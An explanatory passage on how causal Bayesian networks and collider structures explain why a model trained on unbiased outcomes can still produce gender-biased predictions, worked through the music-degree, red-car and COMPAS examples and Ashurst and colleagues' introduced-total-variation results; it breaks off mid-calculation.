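# Collider Structures in Causal Bayesian Networks: How Discrimination Passes an Independence Check and Reappears in Predictions

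## Background: causal graphs, independence and fairness criteria

A machine-learning model's predictions can be lower for women than for men even when gender is not one of its inputs and the women and men in the population do equally well, on average, on the outcome it predicts.

The explanation is a collider, a variable with two separate causes. Researchers study such cases with causal Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows show direct influence and probabilities describe how each variable depends on its causes. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, gave the standard example, a music degree in which women get lower marks than equally able men in the first test but not in the last. In this literature, A is the sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as gender or race that should not put people at a disadvantage. X stands for the model's inputs,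 Y for the outcome (or label) it learns to predict, and Ŷ ("Y-hat") for its prediction about a particular person.

### Bayesian networks and their causal reading

A Bayesian network combines a directed acyclic graph with a set of probability distributions. The graph consists of variables and arrows, arranged so that nobody can follow the arrows from a variable back to itself. Each variable has a distribution given its parents, the variables whose arrows point straight at it. Multiplying these distributions gives the probability of any combination of values:

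p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × p(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, use a weather example to show why it helps to factor a joint probability along a graph. Few people could guess the probability that there are clouds but no rain, and that the pavement is dry yet slippery. If the graph is the chain clouds → rain → wet pavement → slippery pavement, this probability is the product of four others that are easier to estimate. Their rough estimates are 0.5 for clouds, 0.75 for no rain given clouds, 0.9 for dry pavement given no rain, and 0.05 for slippery pavement given that it is dry, which multiply to about 0.017. The chain also reduces the number of separate probabilities needed to describe all four yes-or-no variables from 15 to seven.

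The definitions so far do not refer to causes. An arrow from rain to wet pavement and an arrow from wet pavement to rain can encode the same probabilities. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, point out that a distribution usually fits several graphs whose arrows run in different directions. In a causal graph, each arrow also stands for a direct influence, and each variable's distribution given its parents describes a mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. For example, hosing down the pavement wets it without making rain more likely. To represent an intervention on a variable, one deletes every arrow into it, fixes its value, and leaves the remaining conditional distributions unchanged.

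Observing and intervening can therefore give different answers. Chiappa and Isaac use the example of weekly exercise and heart health, which are both influenced by age. Records of people who exercise a lot mix the effects of exercise and age. Intervening on exercise would not change anyone's age, so the causal effect comes from comparing people of the same age and averaging over the ages in the population: the sum, over all ages, of p(health | exercise, age) × p(age).

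### Chains, forks, colliders and d-separation

Two variables U and V are marginally independent, written U ⊥ V, if knowing one leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged in the whole population. They are conditionally independent given W, written U ⊥ V | W, if the same holds within every group of cases that share a value of W. Looking within these groups is called conditioning on W. A causal graph is enough to answer many questions about independence without any numbers, because three consecutive variables on a path can have only three arrangements.

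In a chain, U → W → V, U affects V through W. For example, a light switch affects a circuit, which affects a bulb. The switch's position is a good predictor of whether the bulb is on, but it adds no information once we know the state of the circuit. In a fork, U ← W → V, the middle variable is a common cause of the other two. Hot days bring more ice cream sales and more violent crime, so the two rise and fall together, but they are unrelated among days of the same temperature.

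A collider, U → W ← V, does the opposite. Its two causes are independent until someone conditions on it. Pearl and colleagues imagine a college that gives scholarships either for unusual musical talent or for very high grades. Talent and grades are unrelated in the general population, but a scholarship holder with no musical talent must have very high grades.

Suppose someone tosses two fair coins independently, and a bell rings if at least one lands heads.

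| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Bell | Probability | Probability once the bell has rung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Rings | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Heads | Tails | Rings | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails | Heads | Rings | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Tails | Tails | Silent | 1/4 | 0 |

Before the ring, coin 1 is heads with probability 1/2, whatever coin 2 shows. The ring rules out the last row, where both coins are tails. Coin 1 is heads in two of the three remaining rows, which are equally likely, so the probability that it is heads rises to 2/3. The same is true of coin 2. If we then learn that coin 2 is tails, coin 1 must be heads. If we learn instead that coin 2 is heads, the probability that coin 1 is heads falls back to 1/2. Neither coin influences the other, but given the ring, learning the result of one changes the probability that the other is heads.

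The coins also become dependent if we know only that someone reported the bell ringing. Suppose a witness always reports a ring when there is one, and also reports one half of the time when the bell is silent. Given a report, the probability that coin 1 is heads is 4/7. It is 1/2 if we also learn that coin 2 is heads, and 2/3 if we learn that coin 2 is tails. This dependence is weaker than the one we get from hearing the bell itself. When the collider is a sum, the dependence is exact: if two independent numbers add up to 10 and one of them is 3, the other is 7. A test score that adds a person's ability and a penalty for belonging to a group is a collider of this kind. Pearl and colleagues think colliders surprise people because people tend to assume that two things can be related only if one causes the other or something else causes both.

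The rule of d-separation extends all this to graphs of any size. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains either of the following:

- a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
- a collider that is not in Z and has no descendant in Z (a descendant is any variable that the arrows lead to from it).

If Z blocks every path between U and V, then U and V are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. We can extend the coin example with a lamp that lights when coin 2 lands heads, which gives the graph coin 1 → bell ← coin 2 → lamp. Coin 1 and the lamp are independent because the bell blocks the only path between them, but they are dependent among the tosses on which the bell rang. If we also hold coin 2 fixed, they are independent again, because coin 2 is the middle of a fork and now blocks the path. The music-degree graph has the same shape, with gender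 in place of coin 1 and the final score in place of the lamp.

Variables with an open path between them are usually dependent, but this is not guaranteed, because effects along two paths can cancel. In an example from Baer and colleagues, a one-unit rise in A raises B by 3 and C by 2, and D equals −2B + 3C plus random noise. The two paths from A to D contribute −6 and +6, so D is independent of A. Exact cancellation is rare unless someone has arranged it, and the assumption that it does not happen is called faithfulness.

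### Fairness criteria and two kinds of check

Most statistical definitions of fairness are independence statements about A, Y and Ŷ. They became famous through the case of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida, and accused it of bias against black people. Chiappa and Isaac give enough figures for the case to try out each definition.

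Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute, written Ŷ ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means the rate of positive predictions is the same in each group, p(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = p(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1). COMPAS fails this criterion because it classified 58% of black defendants but 33% of white defendants as medium or high risk.

Separation (Ŷ ⊥ A | Y) means that predictions are independent of the attribute among people with the same actual outcome. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal error rates across groups. COMPAS also fails separation. Among defendants who did not reoffend, it rated 44.9% of black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 28.0% of black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk.

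Sufficiency requires Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, meaning that among people with the same prediction, outcomes are independent of the attribute. It is close to calibration by group, where a given score corresponds to the same frequency of the outcome in every group. COMPAS roughly satisfies sufficiency, since black and white defendants in the same risk category reoffended at about the same rate.

Fairness through unawareness concerns the inputs instead. It holds if Ŷ = f(X) and A is not among the variables in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that COMPAS does not use race, so COMPAS passes.

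So the same tool satisfies two of the definitions and violates two. More data would not have resolved the conflict between separation and sufficiency, because the recorded reoffending rates differed: 52% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When such rates differ, no imperfect predictor can satisfy both criteria except in degenerate cases. This impossibility result does not apply to the puzzle, where the rates are equal.

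None of the four criteria is generally accepted. A standard objection to demographic parity is that an employer could satisfy it by choosing carefully among men and at random among women, as long as it selected the same proportion of each. Baer and colleagues distrust separation most, and d-separation shows why. Inputs normally come before the outcome, so a typical graph contains A → X → Y and an arrow from X to Ŷ. Holding Y fixed does not block the path A → X → Ŷ, because Y is not on it, so separation tends to fail even for a sensible model. *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination* (2026) defends a single procedural criterion, equal predictive values across groups, which for yes-or-no predictions is sufficiency. It also criticises unawareness, which it calls the "still dominant paradigm". The usual objection to unawareness is that other inputs stand in for the missing one,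 as a name does for gender or a postcode for race. Some scholars doubt that any formula of this kind captures fairness as a moral notion.

Before a model exists, an analyst can run a simpler test on the data. This label check tests whether the outcome Y is independent of the group A. A check on predictions tests whether the model's output Ŷ is independent of A, which is demographic parity. The two checks are equivalent for a perfectly accurate model, because Ŷ then equals Y. Real models make errors, and those errors can differ across groups, so predictions can depend on A even when the labels do not.

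Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, measure the discrepancy by subtracting one gap from the other. Their introduced total variation is the size of the gap between groups in average prediction, minus the size of the gap in average outcome:

|E(Ŷ | A = a₁) − E(Ŷ | A = a₀)| − |E(Y | A = a₁) − E(Y | A = a₀)|

They illustrate it with a model that predicts from an applicant's degree whether the applicant will pass a hiring test. Among the men, 80% studied maths and 20% statistics; among the women the proportions are reversed. Mathematicians pass 51% of the time and statisticians 49%. The pass rate is then 50.6% for men and 49.4% for women, a gap of 0.012 that an auditor of outcomes might well accept. A model that reports probabilities will predict 0.51 and 0.49 and reproduce that gap exactly. If the model must instead give the yes-or-no answer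 that is most often right, it will predict that every mathematician passes and every statistician fails. The gap in predictions becomes 0.6, and the introduced total variation 0.588. The increase comes from rounding and involves no collider, but it shows that a check on Y cannot replace a check on Ŷ.

### Unfairness as a causal path

All these criteria describe patterns in data, and the same pattern can have innocent or objectionable causes. Chiappa and Isaac propose to locate unfairness in the causes. On their account, a dataset contains unfairness if its causal graph has an unfair causal path (a path that follows the arrows forward) from A to Y or to one of the inputs.

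Chiappa and Isaac use the example of a hypothetical college, loosely inspired by admissions at Berkeley. Admission Y depends on qualifications Q, choice of department D and gender A, and women apply more often to certain departments. The graph has the arrows Q → Y, D → Y, A → D and A → Y. The direct arrow A → Y means that the college may treat a man and a woman differently even if they have the same qualifications and chose the same department. Chiappa and Isaac consider this plainly unfair, while the indirect path A → D → Y is harder to judge.

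In *Causal Bayesian Networks*, an article for general readers, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) describe three versions of a college admissions example in which gender (A) affects department choice (D), which affects admission (Y). If women freely choose departments that admit few applicants, the path from gender to admission through department may be fair. If historical or cultural pressure steers them there, A → D is unfair, and the unfairness carries through to admission. If the choice is free but the college lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer, D → Y is unfair. The admission records could look much the same in all three cases. Choosing between them requires knowledge of the college and of society. It also requires moral judgement, because a path that seems fair when considering the college's responsibility may seem unfair when considering society's.

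The appropriate statistical criterion depends on which causal paths from A to Y are judged unfair. If every path is unfair, predictions should carry none of A's influence, and demographic parity is appropriate. If every path is fair, predictions may carry that influence, and separation or sufficiency is adequate. All three criteria can mislead when the direct arrow is unfair but the path through departments is fair. A system that reflected only free choices of department would fail demographic parity, while a system that copied the college's past decisions without error, bias included, would satisfy separation and sufficiency. Chiappa and Isaac raise the same objection in the COMPAS dispute. Police concentrate patrols and stops on certain neighbourhoods, often ones with many non-white residents, so recorded reoffending is partly a product of race. If so, neither separation nor sufficiency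 was the right test, and their incompatibility hardly matters.

For mixed cases the graph supports a finer measurement, the path-specific effect. Write a for "woman" and ā for "man". The effect along the direct arrow alone is

E[Y_a(D_ā)] − E[Y_ā]

where the term on the left is the average admission rate if the college treated applicants as women but their department choices were those they would have made as men, and the term on the right is the average if they counted as men in both respects. In this simple graph, which has no hidden common causes, an analyst can get at the same thing by comparing men and women who have the same qualifications and applied to the same department.

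Researchers now apply the idea to language models. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, built 60,800 artificial résumés from American population statistics, covering five occupations, and had eight AI models score them. They divided the indirect effect of a protected attribute into a part that runs through education and work experience, which American employment law may excuse as a business necessity, and a part that runs through name and address, which it does not excuse. This revealed five patterns of discrimination that overall measures missed. Overall measures can miss such patterns partly because an advantage along one path can offset a penalty along another. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the variables could be sorted differently. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) also permits exceptions for business necessity, and notes that isolating the effect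 along the chosen paths from data sometimes requires stronger assumptions.

In the college example, every path from A ends at the outcome, so unfair treatment can show up in Y, where an auditor might find it. Chiappa and Isaac's definition also covers unfair paths that end at an input. If A distorts X, and X has no influence on Y, the data can pass the label check even though the model learns from the distorted input.

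## The music-degree example: why the final score shows no trace of the bias

Chiappa and Isaac's music-degree example has four variables. A is a student's gender, X is the score on an ability test at the start of the degree, and Y is the score on another ability test at the end. M is the student's musical aptitude, which affects both scores but is not in the college's records. Suppose the college trains a model on past students to predict Y from X, and plans to use its predictions to award scholarships to new students.

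### One path, blocked at the initial score

The graph is A → X ← M → Y. The arrows from M mean that students with more aptitude tend to score higher on both tests. The arrow from A to X represents discrimination by the examiners at the first test, who give women lower marks than men of the same aptitude.

The example also assumes that three arrows are absent. None runs from A to M, so women and men have the same distribution of aptitude. None runs from A to Y, so the final examiners mark women and men by the same standard. None runs from X to Y, so a low initial score does not itself affect the final score, for example by discouraging the student. A real college might not meet these conditions.

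Only one path connects gender (A) to the final score (Y), and it runs through X. Both arrows on the path point into X, so X is a collider and blocks the path as long as nobody conditions on it. By d-separation, Y is independent of A.

Multiplying the probabilities gives the same result. The joint distribution is

p(a, m, x, y) = p(a) × p(m) × p(x | a, m) × p(y | m)

To find how gender and the final score vary together, we sum over all values of the initial score and of aptitude. The initial score appears in one factor only, p(x | a, m), and these probabilities add up to 1 for any gender and any aptitude. The factor therefore drops out, and it was the only one that linked gender to anything else:

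p(a, y) = p(a) × Σ p(m) p(y | m) = p(a) × p(y), where the sum runs over all values of m

This derivation does not depend on the strength of the arrows. The first examiners could take one mark or fifty off every woman's score, and women's final scores would still have the same distribution as men's. In Baer and colleagues' example, by contrast, the paths cancel, and a small change in either effect would have exposed the dependence. A larger sample or a more sensitive test would not reveal a dependence in the music degree, because gender has no effect on the final score.

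The independence disappears among students with the same initial score. If a woman and a man both got 60 on the first test, she got hers despite a penalty, so she probably has more aptitude and will probably get a higher final score. Conditioning on X opens the path between A and Y, so Y depends on A given X. Conditioning on aptitude (M) as well would close the path again, because M is the middle of the fork X ← M → Y, but the college has no record of aptitude.

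The prediction Ŷ is a function of X, so it adds an arrow X → Ŷ to the graph. This creates a second path from gender, the unblocked chain A → X → Ŷ. The first examiners' bias therefore affects the prediction even though it never affects the outcome. Chiappa and Isaac warn more generally that a model's inputs can carry unfair patterns into its predictions even when those patterns have nothing to do with the outcome.

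### The example in numbers

Chiappa and Isaac also give a linear version of the example:

X = αA + βM
Y = γM

Let A be +1 for men and −1 for women, with equal numbers of each, and let aptitude M have mean 0 and variance 1. If α = 0.5 and β = γ = 1, then the initial score is X = 0.5A + M and the final score is Y = M. The final score measures aptitude perfectly, while the initial score is half a point too high for men and half a point too low for women. Only the one-point difference matters, because examiners who took a full point off women's marks and left men's alone would produce the same data once the scale was shifted to make the overall average zero. One point is a severe penalty, equal to one standard deviation of aptitude, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

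A linear predictor that sees only the initial score has the form Ŷ = θX. (It needs no constant term because both scores average zero.) Training chooses the slope θ that makes the average squared error as small as possible. Since A and M are independent and both average zero, this error splits into two parts:

E[(Y − θX)²] = (γ − θβ)² + θ²α²

With the chosen numbers, it is (1 − θ)² + 0.25θ². The first part is the error from understating differences in aptitude, which vanishes at θ = 1. The second part is the error from treating the examiners' bias as if it were aptitude, and it grows with θ. The best compromise is

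θ = γβ/(α² + β²) = 1/1.25 = 0.8

At this slope the average squared error is 0.2, compared with 0.25 if the model used the initial score as its prediction and 1 if it predicted zero for everyone. The model therefore predicts quite well, accounting for 80% of the variance in final scores.

Substituting the formula for X gives the prediction in terms of gender and aptitude:

Ŷ = 0.8 × (0.5A + M) = 0.4A + 0.8M

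Average aptitude is zero for both genders, so the average prediction is 0.4 for men and −0.4 for women. The average final score is zero for both. The gender gap is therefore 0 in outcomes and 0.8 in predictions, so the introduced total variation is 0.8.

A man and a woman both have average aptitude, M = 0. The first examiners give him 0.5 and her −0.5. The model multiplies each score by 0.8 and predicts 0.4 for him and −0.4 for her. At the end of the degree, both score 0, so the model overpredicted his score by 0.4 and underpredicted hers by the same amount.

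A different woman also scored 0.5 on the first test, the same as this man. To reach 0.5 despite the penalty, she must have an aptitude of 1. The model cannot distinguish them, so it predicts 0.4 for both, but she goes on to score 1 and he scores 0.

| Student | Aptitude M | Initial score X | Prediction Ŷ | Final score Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Woman with the same aptitude | 0 | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
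| Woman with the same initial score | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1 |

The last two columns of the first and third rows show how conditioning on X opens the path. At any given initial score, women's final scores are exactly one point higher than men's, although women and men do not differ overall. Both can be true because women are more common among the low initial scores and men among the high ones.

The gap would matter if the college acted on the predictions. Suppose it gives a scholarship to every student whose predicted final score is above average (zero). Men then need an aptitude above −0.5 and women need one above 0.5. If aptitude follows a bell curve, 69% of men and 31% of women will get a scholarship, although half of each group will finish above average.

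Changing α changes the size of the gap in predictions but never creates one in outcomes. With β = γ = 1, the gap in predictions is 2α/(1 + α²). It is zero when the first examiners are fair, rises to a maximum of 1 at α = 1, and falls to 0.8 at α = 2. At α = 2, women's initial scores are four points lower than those of equally able men, and the score is such a poor guide to aptitude that the best slope is only 0.2. A less biased test can therefore lead to the same disparity in predictions as a much more biased one, because the model gives its score more weight.

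### From red cars to music tests

The music-degree example uses a structure that Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) with an example about car insurance. An insurer wants to predict how often a driver will have accidents. Aggressive driving, which the insurer cannot observe, causes accidents and also makes people more likely to prefer red cars. People of a certain race are also more likely to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. If the insurer charges more for red cars, it will on average charge members of that race more.

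The red car example has the same graph, with race as A, the red car as X, aggressiveness in place of aptitude, and accidents as Y. The linear equations are also the same. Kusner and colleagues allow A and the hidden variable to have any variance, and their formula for the slope reduces to the one above when both variances are 1.

They wanted to illustrate counterfactual fairness. A prediction is fair in this sense if it would have been the same had the person's race been different, with everything that race does not cause held fixed. If the average woman in the music degree had been a man with the same aptitude, her initial score would have been 0.5 instead of −0.5 and the model would have predicted 0.4 instead of −0.4, so the model fails this test. Kusner and colleagues point out that any predictor that uses X alone, linear or not, is unfair unless it gives everyone the same prediction,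 because changing A always changes X.

In 2019, Chiappa and Isaac adapted Kusner and colleagues' red car example, keeping the mathematics but replacing race with gender and the red car with a test score. They explained the result as the opening of a closed path at a collider, whereas Kusner and colleagues had reasoned from counterfactuals.

In the red-car example, a preference for red cars harms nobody, and the insurer creates the unfairness by basing prices on it. This is why Kusner and colleagues write that leaving out race "may introduce unfairness into an otherwise fair world". In the music-degree example, the examiners have already treated women unfairly before anyone trains a model, and the model carries that unfairness into a new decision. The test score is also supposed to measure aptitude, whereas a car's colour isn't meant to measure anything. The music-degree example is therefore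 the better guide to admissions tests, staff appraisals and other assessments, where the usual worry is that the assessment itself is biased.

Ashurst and colleagues adapted the music degree in 2022, crediting both earlier papers. In their version, aptitude is either high or low and students either pass or fail each test. Women with high aptitude fail the first test more often than men with high aptitude, while students with low aptitude pass at the same low rate whatever their gender, so the bias no longer shifts every woman's score by the same amount. Every man with high aptitude passes the first test, so a man who fails it must have low aptitude, but a woman who fails may have either. In the linear version, a student's score and gender together always reveal aptitude exactly, but here a pass leaves some doubt about anyone's aptitude.

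Ashurst and colleagues also added the prediction and the training objective to the graph as variables. This let them ask more generally which graphs allow a model to do better on its training objective by introducing a disparity that the outcomes lack. They note that earlier researchers had described something similar in image classification, where a feature of the picture can be related to both the label and the sensitive attribute even though the label and the attribute are unrelated.

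Other researchers have used the insurance story to test their methods. In *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting* (2019), the attribute is gender, and claims depend on the driver's aggressiveness and inattention. The model is given the car's colour, which is strongly correlated with gender and aggressiveness, and the driver's age, which is unrelated to gender. *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) replaces colour with engine power, which equals 3 × gender + 8 × aggressiveness, while accidents equal 20 × aggressiveness. A classifier given only engine power scored 0.36 on the paper's measure of unfairness.

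### Why a biased score is not the usual proxy

Most explanations of why fairness through unawareness fails cite proxies, features such as names or postcodes that stand in for the missing attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) adds that a combination of features, such as a person's browsing history, can also reveal gender. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a lender whose AI system has no data on skin colour but learns that people from one postal code often default. If most people there belong to one ethnic group, the system can treat that group differently without recording ethnicity.

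Sometimes the proxy and the attribute are nearly inseparable. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) cites the 1990 Dekker case, in which the European Court of Justice treated pregnancy as inextricably linked to sex and held that a decision based on pregnancy was sex discrimination.

Chiappa and Isaac mention neighbourhood as a proxy for race and then say their own example shows "a more subtle issue" with unawareness. The difference lies in why a feature is useful for prediction. Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, sets two conditions for proxy discrimination by an algorithm. Its use of a neutral-looking trait must disproportionately harm a protected group, and the trait must be useful because it correlates with the prohibited characteristic. In one of Prince's examples, a car insurer uses the fact that a customer shops at a men's clothing store, which helps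 to predict claims because it indicates that the customer is a man.

Red cars meet the first condition but not the second. They predict accidents because aggressive drivers like them, and they would still predict accidents if everyone belonged to the same race. By this definition, the insurer in the Red Car story does not commit proxy discrimination. Its practice may still fall under the wider legal category of disparate impact, which covers neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, treat proxy discrimination as a particularly pernicious kind of disparate impact.

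Statistics offers another way to make this distinction. In *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?*, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) were concerned with variables that predict how borrowers will perform only because they stand in for group membership, and that don't predict performance within any group. In a graph, the purest case is the fork X ← A → Y, where X and Y are related only because A influences both. If A is sex, X doesn't help predict Y among men alone or among women alone.

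The initial music score predicts the final score better within each gender than across all students. Its correlation with the final score is 1 among women, because every woman's initial score is exactly half a point below her final score, and it is also 1 among men. Across all students, the correlation is about 0.89.

| | Pure proxy: X ← A → Y | Biased score: A → X ← M → Y |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome differ between groups? | Yes | No |
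| Does X predict the outcome in the whole population? | Yes | Yes |
| Does X predict the outcome within one group? | No | Yes, and better than in the whole population |

The first row shows why the biased score is harder to notice than a pure proxy. A pure proxy is only a stand-in for the group, so it helps predict outcomes only if they differ between groups. If they didn't differ, a well-trained model would ignore it. The label check therefore gives some warning of a pure proxy. A biased score remains useful even when the groups do equally well, so the model will rely on it although the label check finds nothing.

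Broader definitions of a proxy blur this distinction. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* counts as a proxy any feature that correlates with a protected attribute, which includes the initial music score. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026) proposes a test that flags a feature if some range of its values contains a large enough share of one group. If aptitude follows a bell curve, a student with an initial score of −2 has an 88% probability of being a woman, so with a lenient threshold this test would flag the music score too. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, considers the narrower definition insufficient because it depends on the outcome, so the same feature can be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another. This objection is reasonable if the aim is to screen features once and use them in many models. But a test that ignores the outcome cannot distinguish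 a feature that matters only because it reveals gender from a biased measurement of something the college needs to know.

The distinction affects what happens when a developer deletes the feature, which Sharma describes as the typical response to a proxy. A model that loses a pure proxy loses only what it had learned from group membership. Deleting the initial score would leave the college with no information about aptitude, and the average squared error would rise from 0.2 to 1. Many real features lie between these extremes. A postal code may indicate ethnicity and also carry information about income, which affects repayment within every ethnic group. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst, who make the same point about criteria that are relevant to a decision and also happen to reveal group membership.

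## How training on unbiased outcomes produces biased predictions

Training a model means searching for the parameters with the lowest average loss, which grows with the distance between the prediction Ŷ and the outcome Y. The loss formula does not include gender, so a model that overpredicts every man's final score by 0.4 and underpredicts every woman's by 0.4 has the same squared error as a model whose errors are just as large but fall on men and women at random.

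In the linear version of the music degree example, men's initial scores are on average one point higher than women's. The average prediction of a model Ŷ = θX is therefore θ higher for men than for women.

| Slope θ | Average squared error | Gap in average predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Lowering the slope from 1 to 0.8 reduces both the error and the gap. Below 0.8, the gap keeps shrinking but the error rises. Halving the gap to 0.4 doubles the error, because a slope that shrinks the effect of the penalty shrinks the effect of aptitude in the same proportion. Training therefore settles at 0.8. Data on more students would not change this, since 0.8 is the best slope for the whole population. A more flexible model would not help much either. If aptitude follows a bell curve, the best predictor of any shape still has a gap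 of about 0.8.

Ashurst and colleagues investigated which causal graphs allow this. Their measure, introduced total variation (ITV), is positive when a model widens the gap in averages between groups, zero when it reproduces the gap and negative when it narrows it. Because ITV compares only the sizes of the gaps, a model that turned a lead for women into an equally large lead for men would score zero. ITV also uses only the averages of the predictions.

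A perfectly accurate model has an ITV of zero, but a badly built one can introduce a gap almost anywhere. Ashurst and colleagues therefore consider only optimal predictors, which have the lowest expected loss that the available inputs allow. These predictors can introduce a gap only where the inputs leave some doubt about the outcome. Ashurst and colleagues call the gap incentivised if every optimal predictor has a positive ITV.

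### Requisite features

Ashurst and colleagues represent training by adding two nodes to the causal graph. The prediction Ŷ has an arrow from each input, and the loss, written L here, has arrows from Ŷ and Y. The graph for the music degree example then contains the paths A → X ← M → Y → L and X → Ŷ → L.

Next, we find which inputs an optimal predictor needs. Two variables are d-connected, the opposite of d-separated, if at least one path between them is open. An input W is requisite if it is d-connected to the loss L given the prediction and all the other inputs. With the prediction fixed, the loss varies only with the outcome Y, so a requisite input is one that may still help predict Y when the model already has all the others.

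The initial score X is requisite in the music degree because the path X ← M → Y → L is open. If the college could measure aptitude M and gave the model both M and X, holding M fixed would block that path, and the initial score would no longer be requisite. There is always an optimal predictor that uses only requisite inputs, so the college could then drop the initial score without losing accuracy.

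The result for an arbitrary loss function is this:

A graph allows a case in which every optimal predictor has ITV > 0 if and only if some requisite input W is d-connected to A.

The "only if" half has a short proof. Suppose that no requisite input is d-connected to A, and take an optimal predictor that uses only requisite inputs. Those inputs are independent of A, so the predictions are too, and

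E(Ŷ | A = a) = E(Ŷ) for every group a

The gap in predictions is then zero, so it cannot be larger than the gap in outcomes. This would be true of the college that measured aptitude, since M would be the only requisite input and M is unrelated to gender.

For the "if" half, Ashurst and colleagues show how to choose probabilities that produce a gap on any graph that meets the condition. In their construction for the music-degree graph, aptitude is +1 for 60% of people and −1 for 40%, and the outcome equals aptitude. The initial score also equals aptitude in one group, but it is always 0 in the other. The model must predict +1 or −1. It is right about everyone in the first group, so their average prediction is 0.2, the same as their average outcome. In the other group, the best guess for a score of 0 is +1, so the model predicts +1 for everyone, although their average outcome is also 0.2. The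 average predictions differ by 0.8 between the groups while the average outcomes are equal, so the ITV is 0.8.

Nobody lowers the second group's scores in this construction, but their test reveals nothing about them, so the model predicts the most common value for all of them. This favours them here, but if 60% of people had an aptitude of −1, the model would predict −1 for the entire group.

### When the best prediction is the expected outcome

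The condition becomes stricter for many of the losses developers use. With squared error, the best prediction for students who share an initial score is their average final score. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for models that output probabilities, it is the proportion of those students who will pass. Both losses are P-admissible, which means that E(Y | X), the expected outcome given the inputs, is an optimal prediction. Zero-one loss, which counts every wrong answer as 1 and every right answer as 0, is not P-admissible, because its optimal prediction is the most likely answer.

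Under a P-admissible loss, Ashurst and colleagues prove that a graph allows every optimal predictor to have ITV > 0 only if it meets the earlier condition and two more:

- A is not among the inputs;
- A is d-connected to L given the inputs, which means that A may still be informative about Y for someone who knows all the inputs.

The proof takes three lines. Suppose that Y is independent of A given the inputs X. Then for any group a:

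E(Ŷ | a) = E[ E(Y | X) | a ]
= E[ E(Y | X, a) | a ]
= E(Y | a)

The first line holds because the optimal prediction is the expected outcome given X. The second holds because, once we know X, knowing the group does not change the expected value of Y. (This is trivial if X includes A.) The third follows from the law of total expectation, since averaging the expected outcome at each value of X over the members of a group gives that group's average outcome. Each group's average prediction therefore equals its average outcome, and the ITV is zero.

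In the music degree, the step from the first line to the second fails. Given the initial score alone, the linear model predicts 0.8X. Given the score and gender, the expected final score is X − 0.5A, with A equal to +1 for men and −1 for women. Men average 0.5 on the initial test, so the first formula gives them an average of 0.4 and the second gives them 0, which is their true average. Without the independence assumption, the general relation is

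E(Ŷ | a) − E(Y | a) = E[ E(Y | X) − E(Y | X, a) | a ]

The left side is the model's average overprediction for a group. The right side is the average difference between a prediction made without knowledge of the group and one made with it. So under these losses, a model can introduce a gap only if the sensitive attribute would have helped it predict the outcome.

### The open path and the opened collider

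There are two compatible ways to describe what goes wrong in the music degree, and they explain different things. In the first, the examiners' bias reaches the prediction through the open path A → X → Ŷ. In the second, which Chiappa and Isaac give, using the initial score X opens a path between gender and the final score that is otherwise closed at the collider X.

The path A → X → Ŷ carries the bias. If the first examiners started marking fairly, the arrow A → X would disappear, and the predictions would be independent of gender under any loss.

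Under a P-admissible loss, however, an open path from A to Ŷ is not enough to introduce a gap. In the hiring example, a model predicts from applicants' degrees whether they will pass a test. Gender influences the degree and the degree determines the prediction, so the path A → degree → Ŷ is open. But the degree is the middle of a chain, not a collider, so holding it fixed blocks the only path between gender and the test result. The second line of the proof therefore holds, and a model that reports probabilities reproduces the existing gap of 0.012 exactly.

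The gap in average predictions can exceed the gap in outcomes only if gender provides information about the outcome that the inputs do not. This can happen in several ways if the outcome itself depends on gender. If every path between A and Y is blocked to begin with, as in the music degree example, it can happen only when conditioning on the inputs opens a collider. The opened collider therefore allows a model with a P-admissible loss to introduce a gap when outcomes are unbiased, and that gap reaches the predictions through A → X → Ŷ.

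### The yes-or-no music test

In Ashurst and colleagues' version of the music degree example, half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. High-aptitude students pass the final test 95% of the time and low-aptitude students 5% of the time, regardless of gender. On the initial test, all high-aptitude men pass, but only 90% of high-aptitude women do. Low-aptitude students pass it 5% of the time.

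Take 1,000 men and 1,000 women. On the initial test, 500 men with high aptitude and 25 with low aptitude pass, which makes 525. Among the women the numbers are 450 and 25, which makes 475. So 1,000 students pass in all, of whom 950 have high aptitude and 50 have low aptitude. The share of them who will pass the final test is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

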